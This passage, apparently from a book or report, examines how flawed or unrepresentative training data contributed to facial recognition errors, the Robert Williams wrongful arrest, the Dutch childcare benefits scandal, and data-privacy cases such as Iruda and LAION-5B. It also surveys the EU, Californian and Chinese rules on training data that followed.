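In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. They examined two public sets of test photographs and found that most of the people in them were lighter-skinned (79.6% and 86.2%), so they built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist made the final rating of each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and 46.4% were in the darker half.

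| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set but at least 61% of each program's mistakes. The African portraits were often of lower quality than the Nordic ones, which could have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which were sharp and included people of every skin type. On these portraits, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and made no other mistakes.

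None of the companies disclosed its training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could only suggest that the data contained too few faces like those the programs got wrong. Better evidence came later, when Microsoft balanced its datasets and its program soon did far better on Black women, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. This is close to a test of changing only the data, although Microsoft said it had improved the program in other ways too.

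### The federal tests of 2019

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them. A recognition program turns each face into a list of numbers and gives any two faces a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the two faces count as a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

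Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested facial recognition itself for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, they ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million government photographs of 8.49 million people. They noted that *Gender Shades* was widely cited as evidence against facial recognition, even though that study had not tested facial recognition.

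Their results were still bad for the industry. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. In good-quality photographs, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also two to five times more common among women than men. But the gaps varied between algorithms, and a few of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives.

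Grother and colleagues tested finished algorithms without retraining them, and did not try to explain the gaps. But they found that several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. Chinese developers presumably train on more East Asian faces, so this is a strong clue that the gaps come from the training data.

### How an unbalanced training set causes false matches

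Training adjusts a facial recognition model to give two photographs a higher similarity score when they show the same person and a lower score when they show different people. If the training set contains few people from one group, the model has few examples for learning to tell them apart. It may learn features that distinguish the group from everyone else but not its members from each other, and then give photographs of two different members too high a score.

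A small rise in those scores can cause a large rise in false matches. As an invented example, suppose that scores between strangers average 0.20 in group A and 0.30 in group B. In both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the threshold is 0.60.

| Threshold | False matches in group A | False matches in group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 | 43 |
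| 0.70 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 32,000 | 110 |

The threshold is four standard deviations above group A's average but only three above group B's, so false matches are 43 times as common in group B. Raising the threshold to 0.70 makes false matches rarer in both groups but increases the ratio between them. A company could therefore advertise fewer false matches for everyone while a critic complained of a wider relative gap, and both would be accurate.

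### Newer tests and balanced data

The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best error rate in one of NIST's standard tests fell by two-thirds between 2020 and 2025. Yet the most accurate algorithm in March 2025 produced 358 times as many false positives for West African women over 65, about 1 in 50, as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Those are the two most extreme groups, and estimates for small groups are noisy. Across the ten best algorithms, the false positive rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans. The chief scientist of one facial recognition company put the racial gap in practice at a factor of only about 1.5, though he has an obvious interest in a low figure.

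NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of results from ongoing tests, gives under-representation in training data as one possible cause of these false positives. Training on equal numbers from each group often doesn't close the gap, which suggests that under-representation isn't the whole cause. *DenseFace* (2026) describes a model trained on a set with equal numbers of white, African, Asian and Indian faces. At a threshold that gave white people 1 false match per 1,000 comparisons, Africans had about 6 and Indians about 4. A different method of comparing the faces cut those figures to 1.4 and 1.0 with the same training set.

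Even when a dataset has equal numbers of faces from each group, the images can differ in other ways. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Asian and Indian faces in that balanced set consistently appeared larger than the others. *SynthFaces* (2026) avoided some of these problems by training a model on a balanced set of artificial faces. Across five tests, the model's miss rate for the worst-off racial group averaged about 1.1 times its rate for the best-off group, compared with 1.5 times for a model trained on a rival set of artificial faces. But the model with the smaller gap was less accurate overall.

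Most of these tests use fairly good photographs, but the police often search with poor ones. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) covers conditions like those of security cameras, using artificial faces and checking the results against real ones. The same groups got more false matches from eight recognition programs. So the gap is real and training data very probably accounts for part of it, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

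### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 someone stole several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the shop's security video to the Michigan State Police, whose facial recognition search returned an expired driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who had been nowhere near the shop. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) later helped him sue the city, and its *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes what the police did with the match.

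Police put Williams's photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out even though she had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same poor video. A detective then applied for an arrest warrant without telling the magistrate how weak both identifications were. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent 30 hours in custody. It was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false facial recognition match.

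The software's mistake was necessary for the arrest, since the police had no other reason to suspect Williams. It is much less clear that unrepresentative training data was necessary. Grother and colleagues explain that in many investigations the police set no threshold, so the program always returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50. If the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is innocent, however good the training data was. If the thief's photograph was in the database, a better model might have ranked it first. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model trained on more Black faces would have left Williams out.

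The officers' role is easier to establish. They could have checked his alibi and looked for a witness who had actually seen the thief. Detroit's police chief at the time called their handling of the case "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The lineup was also a poor check on the software, because a program that searches for a lookalike tends to find someone a witness could mistake for the culprit.

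The city settled in June 2024. It agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported, and to change its procedures. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) sets out the main changes:

- Police may not hold a lineup on the strength of a match alone, or seek a warrant using only a match and a lineup.
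- Two supervisors must approve a warrant application that follows a match.
- Investigators must record the quality of the photograph they searched with, and how many other photographs of the suspect the search failed to return.
- The department must review every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Its rules all govern how police use the technology. The only one that relates to the data fault requires officers to be taught that the technology misidentifies people of colour more often. Detroit did not have to buy a more accurate program or ask its supplier about training data.

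Such rules can fail too. New York police already treated a match as only a lead when they arrested Trevis Williams (no relation). The victim picked him out of a photo lineup, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that people often can't spot the software's mistakes and are themselves worse at recognising faces of other races.

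### Bans, moratoria and reversals

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. By then, *Gender Shades* was well known, and the ACLU had run a publicity test in 2018 in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a confidence threshold of 80% rather than the 99% Amazon recommended for police work. The NIST tests came seven months after the ban, and the Williams arrest came after those tests.

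Three companies limited their sales of facial recognition in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and later made the suspension indefinite. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law regulated it. All three announcements came about two weeks before newspapers reported the Williams case, so his arrest can't have prompted them. Police could still buy from specialist firms such as Clearview, which many American forces use.

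Boston banned city use of the technology the same month, followed by Portland, Oregon, in September and Minneapolis in early 2021. Portland also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

Some legislators soon changed their minds. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022, when murders were rising. Virginia nearly banned local police from using it in 2021, then permitted it the next year on condition that the software scored at least 98% for accuracy in NIST's tests, with little variation between demographic groups. That condition addresses faulty training data more directly than any of the bans, because a developer might need better data to meet it.

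In 2026 the United States still has no federal law on facial recognition. Maryland limits police searches to certain serious crimes, while Montana and Utah require a warrant. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that five Democrats and allies in Congress reintroduced a bill in September to stop federal agencies from acquiring the technology and to withhold some grants from states without similar bans. The ACLU filed two more wrongful arrest suits this year, in Maryland and Florida.

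The European Union's AI Act has restricted police use of live facial recognition in public places since February 2025, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and suspects in serious crimes. It also bans companies from building recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras. Searching recorded footage, as Detroit did, remains legal under stricter conditions. The Act separately sets data-quality requirements for high-risk systems.

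### Bias or surveillance

*Gender Shades* came before these rules and campaigners cited it constantly, which supports the view that a data fault drove them. But people may have mainly feared being watched, with the evidence of bias helping them make their case.

The content of the rules supports the second view. If legislators had mainly wanted to correct a fault in the data, they would probably have required accuracy tests or more representative training sets, as Virginia partly did. The city bans apply even to a program that never makes a mistake. San Francisco put its ban in an ordinance that also required departments to seek approval for other surveillance equipment, such as licence plate readers, which do not recognise faces. The ordinance cited both racial injustice and constant government monitoring as reasons.

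More recent campaigns also mix the two concerns. Guerrero's *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (2026) describes New York City bills whose supporters worry about what scans in shops and homes could mean for immigrants. In Maui, Hawaii, a council committee considered a facial recognition bill together with one on licence plate readers, although the police there do not yet use facial recognition. The committee approved the plate reader bill by 7 votes to 1 and postponed the facial recognition bill (Maui Now, *Maui Council panel advances license plate reader bill*, 2026).

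Even so, the evidence of bias probably strengthened the case for regulation. It turned a general worry about privacy into a specific injustice with identifiable victims, and it gave politicians who were not against police surveillance a reason to vote for limits. It may have decided close votes, but there is no way to check. The evidence mattered most for the narrower rules in Virginia and Detroit, which let the police keep using the technology.

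### Whether better accuracy weakened the case for bans

The industry began citing accuracy to argue against the bans almost immediately. In early 2020, the Security Industry Association (2020) argued that NIST had found the technology far more effective across racial groups than the public had been told. Two years later, Biometric Update quoted a Corsight executive as saying that the company's latest NIST results helped in "countering claims that bias is damaging" the technology's effectiveness.

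This reply answers people who opposed the technology only because it made mistakes, and Virginia's law in effect accepted it. The reply doesn't answer the objection to surveillance, because a program that recognises everyone correctly is better at tracking them. *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, a page by the campaign group Ban the Scan, lists the bans in San Francisco, Boston, Portland and Minneapolis as models for New York.

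Better accuracy also doesn't guarantee fewer wrongful arrests, because police may run more searches. If 1 search in 1,000 leads to a wrongful arrest, a police force that runs 10,000 searches a year will wrongly arrest 10 people. If a better program halves the risk per search but the police run three times as many searches, the number rises to 15. By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people. A month later, the ACLU put the number at more than a dozen. One of the most recent victims was a white grandmother from Tennessee, who spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

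## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. One of the office's tools was a model trained on past benefit applications, so people often cite the scandal as an AI disaster. The model was one of several causes, and probably not the main one.

### The benefit and the search for fraud

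The Netherlands introduced the benefit in 2005 to help parents pay for registered childcare. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the state covers a third of the cost for high-income families and up to 96% for low-income families. The state pays the benefit in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so parents may have to repay some of it.

Advance payments attracted fraudsters. In 2013 the Dutch media reported that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. These were housing and healthcare benefits, but ministers promised tougher checks on the whole system. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), the report of an inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, describes the consequences. The tax office received €25 million for extra checks,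 but had to recover that sum every year by reducing unjustified payments. Its managers worked to that target until 2019.

These checks were dangerous for parents because of an older all-or-nothing practice. If officials found a missing signature, or a parent who hadn't paid their full share of the fees, the tax office reclaimed the benefit for the entire year. Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000, the state pays €9,000, and the parents pay €900 of the €1,000 they owe. The parents would have to repay all €9,000. If the office instead covered 90% of the €9,900 actually spent, they would have to repay €90.

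The law didn't require the all-or-nothing rule. In 2009 the government's own lawyer advised the tax office to judge each case individually, and thought the rule was arguable at best. The office adopted it anyway, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld it until October 2019. Parliament had also passed the benefits law without a hardship clause, which would have let officials make exceptions. The cabinet had argued that the tax office needed to work like a machine to handle so many payments.

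### How the model selected applications

The tax office began using its risk-classification model in 2013. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) described the model in its July 2020 report on how the office used applicants' nationality, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Staff proposed indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre, and training determined which ones to keep and how many points each was worth. The resulting scorecard had several dozen indicators. Each month the software used it to give every application a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand. They couldn't see which indicators had produced a score. During a check the office could hold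 back payment, and it often asked parents for more documents.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Being foreign raised the score, though not enough to make it high by itself. Nationality was a poor guide to who was entitled to the benefit, because a French parent registered with a Dutch municipality qualified, as did a parent from outside the EU with a valid residence permit. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that an indicator accounting for lawful residence would have been more accurate and less intrusive.

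The model treated a Dutch citizen with a second nationality simply as Dutch. Many accounts get this wrong, including an article in the AI Incident Database that says the algorithm systematically flagged parents with double citizenship. Officials also used nationality without the model. Amnesty reports that officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians.

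Income also affected the score. According to the magazine Linda, the finance ministry confirmed that the model had used low income as an indicator at various times since at least March 2016. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* cites figures from the broadcaster RTL in which 82.3% of the 1,000 highest-scoring applications came from households with incomes under €20,000.

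### Whether the training data was at fault

There is good reason to doubt the training examples, because the tax office decided which applications counted as "incorrect" and its officials were very strict. If they had rejected a claim over a missing signature, training would have taught the model to look for similar claims. Such examples resemble the records of past policing that Choi called "illegitimate" data.

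Amnesty International also describes a "discriminatory loop", in which a biased model keeps learning from the results of its own selections. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign families each submit one application, and 10% of the applications in each group contain mistakes. Officials check 100 applications from Dutch families and find 10 with mistakes, and check 500 from foreign families and find 50. If the office adds the unchecked applications to the training data as correct, foreign families will seem to make five times as many mistakes. If it adds only the checked ones, the two groups will look the same. Whether the loop occurs therefore depends on how the office built its dataset.

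The evidence for a loop is mixed. In 2018 the office found in training that nationality no longer improved the predictions, and by October it had removed the indicator. That would be surprising if there had been a strong loop. But Eerste Kamer (2024), a document from the Dutch senate, reports that a 2022 analysis also found a discriminatory effect in the indicator "leeftijd-BSN", or "age and citizen service number". Immigrants usually receive that number later in life than people born in the country, so this indicator may have carried the same information as nationality.

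Missing records make the early years hard to investigate. The tax office says it used the nationality indicator from 2013, but it didn't document any training before March 2016. It also told the data protection authority in 2017 that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks, and admitted only in 2019 that its answers had been wrong or incomplete.

Removing nationality might not have spared many individual families. A government analysis of applications from 2014 to 2019 found that people in the highest risk group usually had several characteristics that raised their scores. They would probably still have been selected if one of those characteristics had been different. For many people, nationality therefore fails the counterfactual test, as did each of the two bad temperature readings in the earlier example. Even so, foreigners, single people and people with low incomes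 were over-represented among those selected.

### What happened to the families

Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. If the tax office decided that parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, it refused them an income-based repayment plan and demanded the whole sum in 24 equal monthly instalments. The family in the example above would have owed €375 a month. The office could seize the cars of parents who fell behind, or force them to sell their homes.

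It applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. The government later reviewed a sample of these labels and found that 94% were unjustified by its current standards. Amnesty says that officials applied the label automatically to debts above €3,000. A 2016 memo proposed this. The government sent the memo to parliament the day after the inquiry's last public hearing, and when the inquiry reported, it was still unclear whether anyone had acted on it.

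Families lost their homes and some couples divorced. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children whose parents were caught up in the scandal, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). That figure doesn't show how many of the removals the scandal caused, since some of these families may have had other problems.

By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims, but nobody knows how many of them the model had selected. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected only 7,200 between 2014 and 2019. The government later counted about 79,000 people whom officials checked after the model selected them in those years, but that total seems to include applicants for housing benefit, and many of those checked may not have been harmed.

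The tax office harmed other parents without using the model. A special anti-fraud team investigated childcare providers, and the tax office then stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents who used them. Senior officials assumed, without any data, that about 80% of the parents in such a group were in the wrong and 20% were innocent. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022), an article about the risks of algorithms, tells the story of Chermaine Leysner. She received a demand in 2012 to repay her benefits since 2008, but the tax office didn't start using the model until 2013.

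### Three accounts of the cause

The main investigations blamed different things, partly because they asked different questions.

| | Law | Tax officials | Courts | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary inquiry, 2020 | Too harsh, with no hardship clause | All-or-nothing rule, group checks, false accusations | Upheld the strict rule for years | Outside its remit |
| Data protection authority, 2020 | Not examined | Searched for fraud by nationality | Not examined | Used nationality unlawfully |
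| Amnesty International, 2021 | Harsh rules and no ban on ethnic profiling | Associated ethnicity with fraud | Victims had no effective remedy | Racial profiling by an opaque system |

The Tweede Kamer inquiry concluded that lawmakers, the tax office and the courts had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It mentioned the model only briefly, but parliament had excluded risk profiles that used nationality from the inquiry's remit, so the brief mention is weak evidence that the model was unimportant.

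The data protection authority found that the tax office had broken privacy law and discriminated by using nationality in the model and in its searches for organised fraud. The tax office had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities without needing them. The authority did not examine whether the repayment demands were fair. But DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the authority's chairman considered the Council of State guilty of discrimination.

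Amnesty criticised the model most harshly, calling it racial profiling. The government replied that recording whether someone was Dutch did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor, but Amnesty said this argument had "no merit". Amnesty did not attribute all the harm to the model, which it described as a "small but important" aspect of the scandal.

None of the three tested how a model trained on better examples would have behaved, but the model's effect can be compared with that of the all-or-nothing rule. If the rule had been proportional, a biased model would still have subjected too many foreign parents to checks and delays, but the family in the example would have owed €90. With the all-or-nothing rule in place, even a perfectly fair model would have flagged parents who had made small mistakes, and the office would have demanded €9,000. The rule therefore probably caused far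 more of the financial damage than the model did, though the model affected which parents suffered it.

### The resignation and compensation

The inquiry reported on 17 December 2020, and the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. The political consequences were smaller than they might seem. An election was due in March anyway, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won it, and a year after resigning he formed a new government with the same four parties.

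Five days after the inquiry's report, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021 it had paid 19,000 people and was compensating about 70,000 children. Amnesty objected that the fixed sum did not compensate anyone for discrimination. Disagreements between agencies and a complicated procedure slowed compensation, and in October 2021 the responsible minister warned that it could take a very long time. Parents could apply until the end of 2023, and the government was still settling claims for further damage in 2025.

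The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021 (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). In 2022 it imposed another fine of €3.7 million over a blacklist of at least 244,273 suspected fraudsters, which officials had also consulted when building risk models. Both fines came out of public money, so they cost taxpayers more than they cost the officials responsible.

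A second parliamentary inquiry looked at fraud policy more broadly. At a hearing, it asked an analyst from the consulting firm Deloitte how the model worked (Tweede Kamer, 2023). The analyst had joined the firm's project for the benefits office in 2013. In 2024 the inquiry concluded that the institutions involved had been "blind to people, blind to justice".

### What changed for algorithms

The tax office stopped using the model in July 2020, after a report by the accounting firm KPMG. The office reused some of the model's applicant data to train a new model that predicts who will face problematic repayments, but it did not reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect applications.

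Amnesty had called for a public register of government algorithms, compulsory human rights assessments, a ban on using nationality to score people for fraud, and a ban on self-learning algorithms in important government decisions. The government opened a register in December 2022, but agencies could at first choose whether to list their systems. In January 2023 the data protection authority set up a unit to coordinate regulators' supervision of algorithms. Neither the register nor the unit sets rules for choosing or labelling training data.

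NL Times' *Dutch government not eliminating risks of ethnic profiling* (2024) reports Amnesty's view that the government had still not taken effective and binding measures against ethnic profiling, and that supervisory bodies had too little power.

The scandal also became a standard example in the debate on the EU AI Act, where campaigners cited it to argue that public bodies should assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The final Act requires this for many high-risk systems. But the European Commission's first proposal, published three months after the cabinet resigned, already classed systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk. The scandal probably made it easier to argue for strong rules on government algorithms, but nobody has shown that the Act's separate duty on data quality came from it.

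The Dutch tax administration was still working on the problem in 2026. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had placed it under special supervision in 2024 and urgently asked in *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) for a plan to test the tools that automatically select people for checks. The tax administration sent a plan on 1 December 2025, and the authority responded in *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026). Such tests could reveal a training fault, but they came more than five years after the authority had found the old model discriminatory.

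So a government can resign over a scandal that involves a trained model and still leave training largely unregulated. The most important correction was ending the all-or-nothing approach to benefits, which the cabinet did in December 2019, more than a year before it resigned. That was a sensible priority if the approach had caused most of the harm. Privacy law did restrict the data the tax office could use, by making the nationality indicator illegal, but that law predated the scandal's exposure. NL Times (2026) reported in May that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

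## Laws on training data and what prompted them

Although the Dutch scandal led to no rule on training data, the European Union, California and China all adopted such rules without a disaster like thalidomide or Piper Alpha to prompt them. Their legislators and officials acted mainly on worries about discrimination, copyright, privacy and, in China, political content.

### Data quality in the EU AI Act

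Article 10 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, policing and public benefits. The current text, the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires the datasets for training and testing such a system to be relevant, representative enough for its purpose and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The datasets must also suit the places where customers will use the system and the people they will use it on. A company that sold the skin cancer app across Europe after training it almost entirely on pale skin would probably break this rule.

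Developers must also know where their data came from and how staff labelled it, state what they assume it measures, look for gaps, and examine it for biases that could endanger health or cause illegal discrimination. The article specifically mentions systems whose outputs affect their later inputs, the feedback loop that Amnesty described in the Dutch case. The article covers only datasets, so a developer with excellent data but a badly chosen reward signal could comply with it.

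No incident seems to have prompted Article 10. The Act's stated reason, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, is that good data helps a system work safely and not discriminate. The Commission had already proposed requirements for training data in a white paper of February 2020, months before newspapers reported Robert Williams's arrest and almost a year before the Dutch cabinet resigned. That paper cited *Gender Shades* in a footnote, so research into a data fault is more likely to have influenced Article 10 than any incident is.

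Companies do not have to comply yet. Most high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, which took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. They did not publish the first one, on quality management, until that month.

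The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also made some data faults easier to find. To compare error rates between ethnic groups, developers need to know people's ethnicity, but European privacy law restricts the use of that information. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems use it, in exceptional cases, to detect bias. The amendment extends that permission to other developers and to organisations that use AI.

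### The EU's public summaries

The AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, differently. Their developers must publish a summary of what they trained on, using a compulsory template. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the contents:

- the types of data, and the amount of each within broad ranges
- the large public datasets the developer used
- whether it trained on its users' data or on artificial data
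- the names of its web crawlers, and the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped (small firms list the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer)
- what it did to respect copyright and remove illegal content.

The summary is meant to help people, especially copyright holders, enforce their rights without revealing developers' trade secrets. This compromise leaves large gaps. A developer that scraped 3 million domains would list only 300,000, and an illustrator whose small website was among the other 2.7 million could not tell from the list that it had been scraped.

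The duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Many companies ignored the duty before then. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search for every published summary had found five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although many major developers had released updated models.

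### California's AB 2013

California also relies on disclosure. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the law, which since 1 January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data on their websites. The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022. The documentation must cover twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, how the developer cleaned them, and when it collected them. A developer could disclose that its data was badly unrepresentative and still comply. Systems used only for security or for flying aircraft are exempt, as are defence systems available only to the federal government.

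The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, gives bias, false answers, privacy and copyright as reasons for the bill but does not mention any accident. It quotes a *New York Times* investigation into how technology companies had cut corners to get training data. The bill's author, Jacqui Irwin, said she wanted consumers to have more confidence in AI. Industry groups objected that the bill covered harmless systems and could expose business secrets.

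At that stage the bill covered AI in general, and California's labour federation supported it partly because employers use AI to decide whom to hire. The final law covers only AI that generates content such as text or images. It therefore doesn't cover a program that only scores job applicants, although unrepresentative data could do more harm there than in an image generator. The narrower bill passed the two houses by 75 votes to 0 and 38 to 0, according to the Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk*. Kefauver's drug bill also passed unanimously, but only after the thalidomide disaster.

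Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is challenging the law in court, arguing that California is taking its trade secrets and violating its right to free speech. California replies that the public has an important interest in knowing what companies train on (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). OpenAI and Anthropic chose to comply, and the encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* cites legal commentators who think this weakens xAI's trade-secret argument. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that xAI asked an appeals court on 18 November to reverse that decision, and that the court had not ruled by 28 November.

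### China's sampling thresholds

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, circulated draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) notes that the rules took effect on 15 August that year. They apply to services for the public in mainland China. Developers must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take effective measures to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse, whereas the April draft would have made them guarantee those qualities. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act required data to be "free of errors and complete", and the Council and the European Parliament softened this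 requirement, in Article 10, in much the same way.

In early 2024 a national standards committee published a document setting numerical thresholds for these duties, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Before collecting data from any source, a developer must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The developer must check again after collection and then filter the data. People then examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must pass. Software examines at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.

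For an invented dataset of 100 million documents, the two inspections would look like this:

| Inspection | Documents examined | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| By people | 4,000 | 160 |
| By software | 10 million | 200,000 |

Suppose 1.5% of the documents, or 1.5 million, are still bad after filtering. The human inspectors would find about 60 and the software about 150,000, so the dataset would pass both inspections. If 5% were bad, the human inspectors would expect to find 200 and the dataset would almost certainly fail.

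The thresholds therefore catch data that is bad overall, but they don't protect against rare faults. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a hidden trigger. If the dataset contained 250 such documents, the chance of even one appearing among the 4,000 inspected would be about 1%, and one failure is allowed anyway. The inspections can't find missing data either. Inspectors looking through 4,000 correctly labelled pictures of pale skin would have no reason to fail any of them.

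The 2024 document's definition of a failure shows what the government was worried about. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Discrimination, business secrets and people's privacy come later. An accurate account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would probably count as a failure. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator, so the thresholds work much like conditions for a licence. A successful product prompted these rules, and the regulator could act quickly because it didn't need a legislature to vote.

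### The chatbot that learned from private messages

Two scandals began with training data. The South Korean company Scatter Lab released Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman, in December 2020. Hundreds of thousands of people talked to it within weeks. It made hateful remarks about lesbians and disabled people, and users noticed that some replies contained what looked like real names and addresses. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021.

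The company also ran apps that analysed people's relationships from their messages on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. The country's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained Iruda on about 9.4 billion of these messages from some 600,000 people, without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. Iruda chose its replies from about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, so it could repeat a stranger's words exactly. Users had agreed to a privacy policy that mentioned "developing new services". The regulator decided that this was not consent to use their messages for a chatbot, and in April 2021 it fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000.

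The Iruda case was unusually easy to investigate because the chatbot's replies came directly from the data. But the regulator fined Scatter Lab for breaking privacy law, which did not prohibit the hateful remarks that had caused much of the outrage. Scatter Lab promised to destroy the model and the store of replies, and released a new version in 2022. A month after the fine, the regulator published a non-binding checklist on personal data for AI developers. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, companies with high-impact systems are expected to be able to give an overview of their training data as far as technically possible. This duty took effect five years after the Iruda case, and there is little sign that the case prompted it.

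### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to web images, with captions, that a German nonprofit compiled for training image generators. Stability AI used part of it to train Stable Diffusion, one of the most popular generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse images. He used LAION's scores to pick out images likely to be sexual, then used software to compare them with databases of known abuse images. He identified 3,226 suspected cases, and outside checks confirmed 1,008.

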